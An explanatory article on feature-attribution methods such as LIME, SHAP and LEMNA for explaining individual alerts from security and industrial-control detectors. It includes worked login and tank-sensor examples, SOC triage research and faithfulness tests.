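# Feature-attribution explanations for individual predictions in security and critical-infrastructure operations

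## What are these explanations, and who is meant to use them?

Feature-attribution explanations are scores that show how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to a particular output. Separate software computes them after the model makes its prediction, and the best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. In security and critical infrastructure, they are meant for people who have to act on a model's warnings, such as analysts who watch computer networks for intrusions and operators who run waterworks, power plants and grids. On their own, many detection models give these people only a number.

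A port scan makes a simple example. Someone on the network tries a large number of ports or machines in quick succession to find out which ones answer, and a model flags the traffic. With a bare score, the analyst sees a time, a source address, the word "suspicious" and the figure 0.94. With a feature attribution, the same alert might carry a short table (the figures here are invented):

| Feature | Value | Attribution |
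| --- | --- | --- |
| Connections opened in ten minutes | 1,840 | +0.41 |
| Average connection length | 0.02 seconds | +0.29 |
| Share of logins that succeeded | 0% | +0.17 |
| Data received | 310 kilobytes | −0.06 |

A positive score means that the feature pushed the output towards "suspicious", and a negative score means that it pushed the output away from it. In *SoK*, a survey and test of explanation methods in security, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2022) also use a port scan to show what a good explanation would look like. They would trust the model's decision if it rested on many short connections and few successful logins, because that pattern fits both the structure of a port scan and what an analyst already knows about one.

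### The terms

A feature is one input value to the model, such as a count of failed logins or the water level in a tank. For a model f with N features x₁ to x_N, an attribution method returns a score for each feature, and the screen usually shows only the largest few. These scores are a local explanation because they concern one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across many predictions. The two can differ considerably. For example, connection counts may matter most over a month of traffic, while a particular alert depends mainly on an odd destination address.

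Attribution is a "post-hoc" form of explanation: it describes a model's output after the fact and leaves the model unchanged. A small decision tree, by contrast, can be inspected directly. Some attribution methods work only on certain kinds of neural network, while others are model-agnostic, meaning that they need the model's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. A team that has bought a closed commercial detector can use a model-agnostic method only if it can feed the detector altered inputs and read the results, and the vendor may not provide a way to do this.

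The meaning of an attribution also depends on the kind of model that produced the alert. A classifier learns from labelled examples to assign inputs to classes, such as "port scan" or "normal traffic", so an attribution explains its score for a named class. An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour and raises an alert when observations depart from it, so an attribution explains only their distance from normal, which can be as large for a broken pump as for a hacked one.

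### From alert to decision in a SOC

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. Its central tool is usually a SIEM, a platform that gathers logs and alerts from firewalls, servers and other sources and combines related ones. Practitioners surveyed and interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) tend to call a single detection tool's output an alert and the combined result an alarm, though usage varies.

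First-line (Tier 1) analysts triage alerts, often with a written playbook to consult. They close each alert, investigate it or pass it to senior analysts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which Tier 2 investigates and escalates incidents, and Tier 3 hunts for hidden intruders and does forensic work. Analysts' authority to act also varies. A lead analyst at an outsourced SOC told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team could notify its customers but could not shut down any communications itself. An engineer at another provider said that most analysts are afraid not to raise an alarm with the customer, so they raise many.

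Escalation can fail even when detection works. Before the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target, a newly installed tool detected the malware and the company's SOC in Bangalore noticed the alarm. The alarm then went to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

A first-line verdict can also be right without a good reason behind it. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at one European SOC six cases built from real alarms in their own systems, containing more than 30,000 logged events in total. The analysts judged each alarm true or false and explained why in their own words. They made the correct decision in 83% of cases, but only 39% of their explanations reflected the actual root cause. The sample is small, and Moosmann et al. do not claim that the results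 generalize. Still, the gap matters because anyone who takes over a case, such as a senior analyst, needs the reason as well as the verdict.

### From alarm to action in a control room

An industrial control system (ICS) consists of the sensors, controllers and actuators that run a physical process such as water treatment. Operators monitor the process on displays that show levels, pressures and valve positions. When an alarm sounds, the plant operator has to decide whether the process is safe to keep running, whether to take manual control, and whether to shut something down. A control engineer then works out which component is at fault, or whether someone has interfered with it. These decisions lead to physical actions, and the main worry is physical harm. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*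 defines "safety" in terms of physical harm.

*Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020) reports that plant staff, when questioned, confirmed that people and systems respond very differently to faults and to attacks. It also cites earlier work in which most machine-learning techniques could not distinguish the two. One respondent saw no need to shut down a whole system on the assumption of an attack when a fault might have occurred. The concern is partly economic, since mistaking a sensor failure for an attack can stop entire units at great cost.

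Operators of industrial plants face two further complications that have no close parallel in a port scan. First, it may be unclear who has the authority to act. The SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, attributes delays in real incidents and exercises to uncertainty over who leads containment and who may isolate the control systems. Second, the operator's own view of the plant may be false. US agencies have tracked a group they believe is affiliated with Iran, which has targeted industrial controllers in water systems, energy and government facilities since at least March 2026. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the intruders exploited no software flaw. They connected to exposed controllers with the vendor's own configuration software, and the FBI found manipulated data on operators' displays. If a detector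 drew on the same manipulated values, its explanation would not reflect the plant's real state.

Whoever maintains the model also has a stake in both workplaces. The people in these five roles want rather different things from the same list of features.

| Role | What the person must decide | What a ranking would have to offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-line analyst | Close the alert, investigate it or pass it on | A quick reason to believe or doubt it |
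| Senior analyst | What happened, how far it spread, what to contain | Leads to the right logs and machines |
| Plant operator | Keep running, take manual control or shut down | The part of the process that needs attention now |
| Control engineer | Which component failed, and whether anyone tampered with it | A sensible place to start the diagnosis |
| Model maintainer | Whether to retrain, move the alert threshold or drop a feature | Evidence of what the model relies on |

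Researchers often divide the audience for explanations into broader groups. In *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) distinguish model users, model designers and adversaries, who can study explanations to find a model's weak points. Their "model user" category includes analysts, operators, developers and end-users. They also found several works that either merged users with designers or named no audience.

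### Why most alerts are false

Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector fills the queue with false alerts. Suppose a system records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 99 true alerts and, from the 999,900 harmless events, 9,999 false ones. Only about 1% of the 10,098 alerts are real.

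Catching more attacks would hardly help, because even if the detector found all 100, only about 1% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, it would have to flag only about one harmless event in 10,000, a hundredth of its current rate. Expecting most alerts to be real because the detection rate is 99% is what statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. Ndichu and colleagues credit Stefan Axelsson with formalising it as an obstacle to alert triage and, writing some two decades later, regard it as a main cause of alert fatigue.

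If every alert in this example comes with a ranked list, about 99 of every 100 lists that an analyst reads explain a false alert. The lists can affect only how quickly and how well analysts clear the queue, not how many alerts are in it. At five minutes an alert, clearing the day's queue would take roughly 840 hours.

Real figures can be worse. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed about 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at an American supercomputing centre. The centre's nine-member SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% related to successful attacks. Software handled a subset of these alerts automatically from 2020. The centre runs a deliberately open network, so the proportions may not apply to a company behind a strict firewall. The network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful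 attacks in the period.

### What analysts mean by a false alarm

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. The study combined a survey of 20 practitioners with interviews of 21 people in seven SOCs, mostly British. Of the 20 survey respondents, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and 2 disagreed. An earlier interview study had found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a significant problem, and Alahmadi's team wanted to understand how both findings could be true.

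A "false positive" can be either a false alarm or a benign trigger. In a false alarm, the tool reports a security event that did not happen. In a benign trigger, the tool matches exactly the condition it was designed to match, but the activity has a legitimate business reason. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table". Those words are also a command for deleting part of a database, so every sale set off the alarm for a database attack. The interviewees attributed most of their supposed false positives to benign triggers. Yang and colleagues later found that 49% of alerts at their own site were benign triggers and at least another 27% were real attack attempts that had failed.

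This is awkward for feature attribution. A model that had learned the furniture shop's pattern would presumably, and correctly, rank the words "drop table" highest. The explanation would make the alert look more convincing, but the analyst needs a fact about the customer's catalogue.

The interviewees did want reasons. Some described commercial tools as black boxes that raise alarms with a one-sentence description or none, and an incident responder said they could not have "high respect" for an alarm whose logic the vendor kept hidden. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the complaint is mostly about secret hand-written rules. It seems likely to apply at least as strongly to neural networks, but the study did not test that. People who lose respect for alerts can stop reading them altogether. *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime* (2024)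 reports that three interviewees at industrial companies ignored e-mails about potential anomalies because of the false positives.

### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on machine learning for network intrusion detection, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson describe a "semantic gap" between a detector's results and what they mean to the people who run the network. A detector reports that some traffic is unusual. The operator still has to find out whether it is an attack and whether it matters under local rules, because unusual traffic is often neither hostile nor important.

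A ranked list of features helps analysts, since "unusual because of 1,840 short connections" is more useful than "unusual". But the features are often derived quantities, such as the variance of the time between packets, that no analyst would mention when describing an incident to a colleague. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that had replaced the feature names with integers, which makes an otherwise readable model unreadable. The problem is probably smaller in plants where the features are raw sensor readings that operators know well. Even there, an operator thinks in terms of events such as a valve failing to close, and must infer that event from a list showing a high tank level and a high inflow.

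The information an analyst needs may not be among the features. One of the six cases in the study by Moosmann and colleagues was a port scan, with 15 alerts and 2,034 logged events over four hours. The source was an internal server running a scheduled vulnerability scan. Anyone who looked up the server in the asset database could dismiss the alerts at once, but without that context they looked relevant. The table at the start of this section would fit such a scan, but an analyst couldn't learn from it whose server it was.

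### Three separate questions

An explanation of this kind can succeed or fail in three ways, and success in one does not carry over to the others.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation, such as a ranking of features, matches what the model computes. Researchers can study it using only the model and some data, without asking whether the alert was justified. For example, a model might learn to flag traffic from one range of addresses only because the attacks in its training data happened to come from there. A faithful ranking would put the source address first. From that ranking, the maintainer would learn of a defect, but a first-line analyst might mistake the address for evidence of an attack.

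One test of a feature ranking is whether the top features point to the machine, sensor or action that caused the problem. If an intruder falsifies a tank-level reading and a controller responds by starting a pump, the detector may react mainly to the pump. A ranking with the pump on top would then describe the detector correctly but lead the engineer to the wrong component. The cause may also be somewhere that isn't monitored, and no method can rank a feature that the model never receives. The SANS Institute reports that only about one in eight organisations can see every stage of an attack on their control systems, and that monitoring drops sharply at the controllers and field devices.

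Whether the ranking helps the person depends on the decision, the time available and what the person already knows, and only studies with people can settle it. Helping people is also different from getting them to like the explanation or accept the model because of it. *Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, covers work from the University of Bristol that added explanations to an intrusion detector for industrial plants to encourage operators to adopt machine learning. Operators could well adopt such a system and diagnose faults no better than before. Of the works that Nadeem and colleagues classified, 58% aimed to support the users of a model, yet researchers had evaluated explanations with users in only 14% of cases.

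## How do LIME and SHAP rank the features behind one prediction?

LIME and SHAP both alter an alert's features, run the model again on each altered version and record how the score changes. LIME then fits a simple linear formula to the scores and reports the formula's coefficients. SHAP divides the alert's score among the features using a rule from game theory. Neither method needs access to the model's internals, although some faster versions of SHAP use them.

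### One login alert

In an invented example, a model scores each login between 0 and 1 and gives 0.90 to a login with three unusual features: a run of failed attempts just before it (A), a country from which the user has never connected (B) and an hour in the middle of the night (C). To find each feature's contribution, the explanation software replaces some of the unusual values with ordinary ones and queries the model again. With three features, there are eight possible combinations of unusual and ordinary values.

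| Unusual features kept | Model's score |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.10 |
| A | 0.40 |
| B | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A and C | 0.40 |
| B and C | 0.20 |
| A, B and C | 0.90 |

The failed logins alone raise the score by 0.30, and the new country alone raises it by 0.10. Together they raise it by 0.70, which is 0.30 more than the sum of their separate effects. The night hour adds 0.10, but only when both of the others are present. LIME and SHAP return one number per feature, so they have to assign these joint effects to individual features, and they use different rules to do so.

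### LIME: a linear formula fitted around the alert

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still behave almost linearly near one input. LIME fits a linear approximation around that input in five steps.

1. Describe the input as a list of ones and zeros. A one means that a feature keeps the value it has in the alert, and a zero means that the feature is absent.
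2. Make altered copies by switching off features at random. The number of features to keep is also random, so some copies are nearly intact and others nearly empty.
3. Turn each copy back into an input that the model accepts, and record the model's score for it.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how close it is to the original alert.
5. Choose at most K features and fit a linear formula to the weighted scores. Its coefficients are the explanation.

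The ones and zeros can stand for something other than the model's own features. A text classifier may work on long vectors of numbers that people can't interpret, while the explanation refers to words. For tables of network data, LIME software may turn numbers into ranges. In a worked example by Nadeem and colleagues, a network connection contained 8 packets, and LIME attached a weight of 0.05 to the condition "more than 4 packets". That weight doesn't distinguish 8 packets from 80, because both meet the condition.

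In symbols, LIME looks for the formula g, from a family G of simple formulas, that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the original model, L is the error of the approximation near the input x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set the penalty to zero for a formula with up to K features and to infinity for a longer one, which makes it a hard cap. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long. They therefore pick them with Lasso, a kind of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit the final coefficients by least squares. The error is

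L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

summed over the altered copies, where z′ is a copy written as ones and zeros and z is the same copy in the form that the model reads. The weight of a copy is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is its distance from the alert and σ is the kernel width. A copy at distance σ has 37% of the weight of the alert itself, and a copy at twice that distance has about 2%. With a narrow kernel, the formula describes what happens when very little changes. With a wide one, copies that have almost nothing in common with the alert count nearly as much as close ones.

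The login example shows how much this setting matters. Here D² is the number of features switched off, and the formula is fitted to all eight combinations and keeps all three features. The last row gives the Shapley values, derived in the next part.

| Method | Failed logins | New country | Night hour | Fitted score for the alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 0.700 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.900 |
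| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.573 | 0.373 | 0.053 | 0.860 |
| LIME, very wide kernel | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.775 |
| Shapley values | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.033 | 0.900 |

With the narrowest kernel, each coefficient is the drop in the score when that one feature returns to normal. For example, the score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 without the failed logins. With the widest kernel, each coefficient is the feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features, and the formula no longer reproduces the alert's own score. The features rank in the same order at every kernel width here, but the order could change in a model with stronger joint effects.

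Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no linear formula that fits if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and showing the result to the user, who otherwise can't tell a good fit from a bad one.

The demonstration in the LIME paper is closer to model maintenance than to triage. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity was right on 94% of held-out examples. LIME's explanation of one post gave high weights to message-header words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

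### Shapley values: an average over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are features and the payout is the model's score. If we start from an ordinary login and restore the unusual features one at a time, the amount each feature adds to the score depends on which features have already been restored. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average amount it adds across every possible order.

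| Order of restoring | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| B, A, C | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| C, A, B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| C, B, A | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.033 |

Written as a formula, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

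where d is the number of features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S keep their alert values. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For the failed logins it gives ⅓ × 0.30 + ⅙ × 0.60 + ⅙ × 0.30 + ⅓ × 0.70, or about 0.483.

Only this rule satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the whole payout, which here is 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. Symmetry requires equal values for two features that make the same difference in every combination. The dummy axiom requires a value of zero for a feature that never changes the score. Additivity requires that if a model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

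Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this rule and LIME into one framework, which they named SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. They considered every explanation of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d

where each z′ is one or zero for a feature that is present or absent. LIME's linear formula has this form too. Lundberg and Lee then set three requirements. "Local accuracy" means that the formula reproduces the model's score for the input, and "missingness" means that an absent feature gets no credit. "Consistency" means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's value must not fall. They showed that only the Shapley values meet all three. LIME with the usual settings can break local accuracy, as the 0.775 in the earlier table does.

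The theorem determines only how to divide the score once the values v(S) are known. For most models, obtaining those values requires a further choice.

### What an analyst may conclude from the three numbers

The values 0.483, 0.283 and 0.033 divide up the rise in the model's score from 0.10 to 0.90. An analyst can conclude that the failed logins account for the largest part of the rise and the new country for a little over half as much. This ranking is a reasonable guide to what to check first, so the analyst could check the authentication log and then whether the user is travelling.

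Without the failed logins, the score would fall by 0.70, to 0.20, rather than by their Shapley value of 0.483. That value is an average over six orders, and the failed logins come last in only two of them.

The list also doesn't show that the top two features depend on each other. If the model raises an alert at 0.50, the failed logins alone aren't enough, because they score only 0.40, and adding the night hour doesn't change that. The alert also needs the new country, but an analyst who sees 0.483 at the top could easily think the failed logins were enough. The model also uses the time of day, even though the night hour has a tiny value. In this alert, the hour raised the score from 0.80 to 0.90, which would matter if the threshold were 0.85.

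An employee on holiday who has forgotten a password would produce the same three values, so 0.483 does not mean there is a 48% chance that someone guessed the password.

### What "absent" means

The login example didn't specify which "ordinary values" replaced the unusual features. Most models can't accept a login with no hour or no country, so the software has to fill in a value. The reference data or values it uses are called the background. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) treats Shapley values as a family of definitions that differ in the background they use. Three of these definitions matter most here.

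The fixed-baseline version replaces each absent feature with one set value, such as no failed logins, the home country or 10 a.m. It needs only one query per combination, but the results depend heavily on the values chosen. Zero is a popular choice and is normal for failed logins, but it can be unusual for other features, such as a water tank's level, where it means the tank is empty.

The marginal version fills the gaps from real past records and averages the resulting scores. With K background records, the calculation is

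v(S) ≈ (1/K) Σ f(x^S, x_k^rest)

where x^S holds the alert's own values for the features in S, and x_k^rest holds the values of all the other features in record k. Because the borrowed values come from one record together, they fit each other. They may not fit the values that stay. A login from Australia could receive its hour from a colleague in London, and the model would then score a combination that hardly ever occurs.

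The conditional version fills in missing features using only records that resemble the alert in the features that are kept. For example, it would fill in the hour of an Australian login from other Australian logins. The combinations remain realistic, but with many features there may be few or no similar records, so the software has to estimate what they would look like. The conditional version can also give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, while the marginal version gives such a feature exactly zero. If the model ignored the hour but most foreign logins arrived at night, knowing that a login came at night would make a new country more likely and so raise the expected score.

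Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional expectations and offered two simplifications for computing them. Assuming that features are independent lets the software use marginal expectations instead. Also assuming that the model is linear lets it insert each absent feature's average. Two screens labelled "SHAP" may therefore show different quantities for the same alert, which can change how the features rank.

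The background also determines what the alert is compared with. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) explained a detector for a water-treatment testbed using a background of 500 short recordings, 12.1% of them anomalous, the same share as in the original data. The resulting scores explain why a recording differs from that mixture. With a background of only normal recordings, the scores would explain how the recording differs from normal operation, which seems closer to what an operator would want to know.

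### The cost of trying every subset

Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. That is 8 subsets for the login and about a million for 20 features. The detector in *ShaTS* read 44 active sensors and actuators, which have about 18 trillion subsets. At a million model evaluations a second, explaining one alert exactly would take about 200 days, even with one background record.

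KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, works with a sample of the subsets. It fits a linear formula as LIME does, but it replaces the distance-based weights with

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. The empty and full subsets would get infinite weight, so the software simply forces the formula to match both of those scores. In the login example the other six subsets all receive a weight of ⅓, and the fit returns 0.483, 0.283 and 0.033 exactly. With many features the software scores only some of the subsets, and the result is an estimate that can vary from run to run.

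The number of model evaluations remains large. The water-plant detector read ten seconds of data at a time, with 69 values per second, for a total of 690 inputs. With its automatic setting, KernelSHAP used 3,428 subsets of these inputs. Pairing each subset with 500 background records requires about 1.7 million evaluations for one ten-second recording.

Knowing the type of model allows shortcuts in computing Shapley values. For a linear model with independent features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP computes exact values in polynomial time, so the work no longer doubles with each added feature. Each path through a tree tests only some of the features, so the algorithm can follow many subsets down the branches together. It can also handle one tree at a time and add up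 the results, because Shapley values are additive. DeepSHAP approximates the values for a neural network by passing contributions backwards through its layers. All of these shortcuts require access to the model's internals, so a security team can't use them on a closed commercial detector.

Another way is to do most of the computation in advance. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained networks to output all the attributions for a case in a single pass, which fraud-detection systems need when they have to respond within milliseconds. They trained the networks on the same weighted regression that KernelSHAP solves for each case, averaged over many cases, so new alerts need no sampling. They then compared the networks with long KernelSHAP runs on several sets of risk data. With a baseline of zero, which gave the best agreement, the two methods picked the same top feature in about 90% of cases.

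Published timings cover very different tasks and machines. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by a large image-recognition network took about ten minutes. Franco de la Peña and colleagues set a one-second limit because the water plant records new readings every second. On a workstation with a 16-gigabyte graphics card, KernelSHAP missed the limit in more of the tested settings than their own method did. KernelSHAP ran out of memory in the most demanding setting, which used 8,000 subsets and 320 background records.

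ShaTS saves time by grouping inputs before it computes attributions. It treats all of a sensor's values in a recording as one feature, so there are 44 features however long the recording is. In a test with recordings of 2 to 60 seconds, its running time stayed almost constant, while KernelSHAP's rose past the limit.

Grouping features before computing Shapley values can give a different score from adding up their separate values afterwards. In the login example, treating the failed logins and the new country as one group gives a Shapley value of 0.75, while their separate values add up to 0.767. The difference is small here, but both methods are used to produce "one score per sensor".

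### LEMNA, a method built for security models

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) argued in *LEMNA* that LIME makes two assumptions that often fail in security. The first is that the model is roughly linear near the input. If the boundary between "malicious" and "harmless" bends sharply there, many of the altered copies fall beyond the bend and skew the line that LIME fits. The second is that features act independently. In program code, a byte means little without its neighbours, and recurrent neural networks, which process sequences, learn such dependencies.

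LEMNA, short for Local Explanation Method using Nonlinear Approximation, makes altered copies in the same way as LIME but fits a mixture of K linear formulas:

y = Σ π_k (β_k x + ε_k)

Here π_k is the weight of formula k, β_k holds its coefficients and ε_k is random error. Several linear formulas together can follow a curve that a single one can't. The software then picks the formula that best matches the model around the input and ranks the features by its coefficients.

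For dependence between features, LEMNA adds a constraint known as fused lasso. It limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features:

Σ |β_kj − β_k(j−1)| ≤ S

A small S forces neighbours to have similar coefficients, so they enter the explanation as a group. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a customer review whose explanation is the phrase "not worth the price" rather than the single word "not". They set S to 0.0001 for program code. For PDF files, whose features have no natural order, they set it to 10,000, which effectively removes the constraint.

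The researchers tested LEMNA on a network that finds where functions start in program code and on a classifier of malicious PDF files. In one case, the network correctly marked a byte as the start of a function, and LEMNA ranked the padding just before that byte highest. Compilers often insert such padding before a function, so a human analyst would look for it too. LEMNA's approximation error was about 4 to 17 times smaller than LIME's, but this seems to be the error of the whole mixture, and the user sees the coefficients of only one piece. A more direct test supports the ranking itself. After they blanked the five top-ranked bytes out of 200, the network kept its original answer in at most 25% of cases.

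In an independent test, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) got a different result. For *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, they rebuilt four security systems, including the PDF classifier, and removed the top-ranked features step by step. A faster drop in the model's score means the ranking better captures what the model relies on. LIME did better than LEMNA on all four systems. For the PDF files, the average remaining score was 0.257 with LIME's ranking and 0.405 with LEMNA's, whereas Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better there than picking features at random. Warnecke and colleagues ran LEMNA with three linear pieces instead of six, but Guo and colleagues had reported that going from six to four made almost no difference on program code. The two groups also implemented LIME separately, which may explain part of the disagreement. The case for preferring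 LEMNA in security is currently weak.

The case for LEMNA is weaker still for ordinary tables of network data, which have no sequence for its fused lasso to exploit. When Nadeem and colleagues explained one network connection with all three methods, SHAP ranked the connection state first and LIME ranked the source port first. LEMNA gave a service-type field a coefficient of 1.0 and everything else practically zero. They had switched off LEMNA's feature grouping. They thought LEMNA would do better if numbers were converted into ranges, but they did not test this.

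LEMNA is also slow on large inputs. Guo and colleagues report about 10 seconds per explanation. At that rate, explaining the 10,098 daily alerts in the earlier base-rate example would take a single process 28 hours, although the work is easy to split between processors. Warnecke and colleagues needed about an hour for an Android app with 530,000 features.

### Detectors that predict many sensors

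The calculations so far assume that the model returns one number, but many anomaly detectors return several. One example is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, and the detector raises an alert when the total error is large. An autoencoder that takes readings from 44 sensors has 44 outputs, so the user has to choose which number SHAP should explain.

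The simplest way to explain an autoencoder's reconstruction errors is to add them up and explain the total. *Utilizing XAI technique to improve autoencoder based model* (2021) does this for network traffic. The base value was 0.025, one normal record had an error of 0.01, and one attack had an error of 0.73. The attributions for the attack divide the rise of 0.705 among the features. A feature can score high because the autoencoder reconstructed it badly or because it spoiled the reconstruction of other features, and the total doesn't distinguish between the two.

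In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) first sort the features by reconstruction error and keep those with the largest errors, enough to account for a chosen share of the total error. For each of these features, they wrap the autoencoder in a function that returns only that feature's reconstructed value, then run KernelSHAP on that function. The result shows how the other inputs influenced the reconstruction. The same wrapping would work for a detector that forecasts each sensor's next reading.

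Suppose a tank-level sensor reads 800 millimetres and the autoencoder reconstructs 520 (these figures are also invented). The base value is 560. An open outlet valve contributes −70, a low inflow −20 and a running pump +50, which gives 520. Antwarg and colleagues would list the valve and the inflow as contributing to the anomaly, because they pull the reconstruction away from the sensor reading, and the pump as offsetting it, because it pulls the reconstruction back towards the reading. If the sensor had read less than the reconstruction, positive values would contribute to the anomaly and negative values would offset it.

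This takes a separate KernelSHAP run for every badly reconstructed sensor, so five such sensors take five times as much computation as one. But the operator learns that the tank level is too high for an open valve and a low inflow, which is more specific than "tank level: high score". The scores would look the same whether the level sensor was faulty, the valve had stuck shut while reporting that it was open, or someone had falsified either signal.

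## Do the rankings describe the model correctly?

The rankings often describe the model only roughly. In tests on security models, LIME and SHAP captured some of what the models relied on, but the best results usually came from methods that use a neural network's internals. Repeated runs on the same input could return different features. There are also mathematical limits on what anyone can infer from an attribution, even an exact one.

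### Testing a ranking without an answer key

The true attributions for a large neural network are unknown, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They usually use the deletion test from the previous section, where a faster fall in the score means a better ranking. The login alert, for example, originally scored 0.90. Removing the failed logins, which both LIME and SHAP ranked first, lowers the score to 0.20, and removing the new country as well lowers it to 0.10. A ranking that put the night hour first would do worse, because removing the night hour first lowers the score only to 0.80.

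Other tests use the whole list. A faithfulness correlation test repeatedly resets a random group of features to baseline values and compares the sum of their attributions with the change in the model's output. A monotonicity test adds features in order of importance and checks whether the model's performance keeps rising. Researchers can also replace the network's weights with random numbers, which should change the explanation completely. Nadeem and colleagues cite an experiment in which some gradient-based methods still picked up patterns in the input after the weights were randomized.

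Deletion tests have two weaknesses. The result depends on what value replaces a deleted feature, and setting a tank level to zero may trigger the detector for reasons unrelated to the original alert. A good ranking can also fail the test when features are redundant. If either of two features is enough to trigger an alert, deleting only one of them won't stop it.

The two common measures of stability are the overlap between the top features in repeated runs on the same input, and max-sensitivity, which is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly. Software that printed the same list for every alert would be perfectly stable, so neither measure shows whether an explanation is faithful.

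Sparsity is the degree to which an explanation gives most of the credit to a few features. Bhusal and colleagues measure it with the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, while Warnecke and colleagues measure how many scores are close to zero. Sparsity matters because an analyst can check only a few features, but a sparse explanation can still pick the wrong ones.

"Completeness" has two unrelated meanings. Warnecke's team calls a method complete if it returns a usable explanation for every possible input. In the theoretical literature, completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom, which requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output.

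### Two identical sensors

Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation is supposed to describe. Suppose two sensors measure the level of the same tank and always give the same reading. The detector uses only the first sensor, and its score equals that sensor's reading. Readings are deviations from normal, so they average 0 in the background records, and both sensors read 1 in the alert. The marginal and conditional versions of SHAP produce different attributions for this alert.

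| Sensors that keep their alert values | Score, marginal | Score, conditional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for the first sensor** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Credit for the second sensor** | 0 | 0.5 |

Only the third row differs. The marginal version fills in the first sensor's value from past records, where it averages 0. The conditional version uses only records in which the second sensor shows 1, and in all of those the first sensor also shows 1. Whichever sensor comes first therefore gets the whole rise, and averaging over the two orders gives each sensor half.

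An operator who sees the equal credits may go and inspect the second sensor, although nothing done to it could change the alert. A maintainer might wrongly conclude that the detector would still work if the first sensor failed. If the background records all came from hours when the tank level was the same as in the alert, both versions would give both sensors zero credit.

Researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Supporters of the marginal version argue that a feature the model never uses can't have contributed to its output, and that anyone looking for a defect in the model needs to know which inputs it uses. Critics object that the marginal calculation pairs a high reading on one sensor with a normal reading on the other, which never happens in this plant. That does no harm here, because the detector ignores the second sensor. But a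 neural network trained on both sensors could return almost any score for such a pair, and that score would go into the average.

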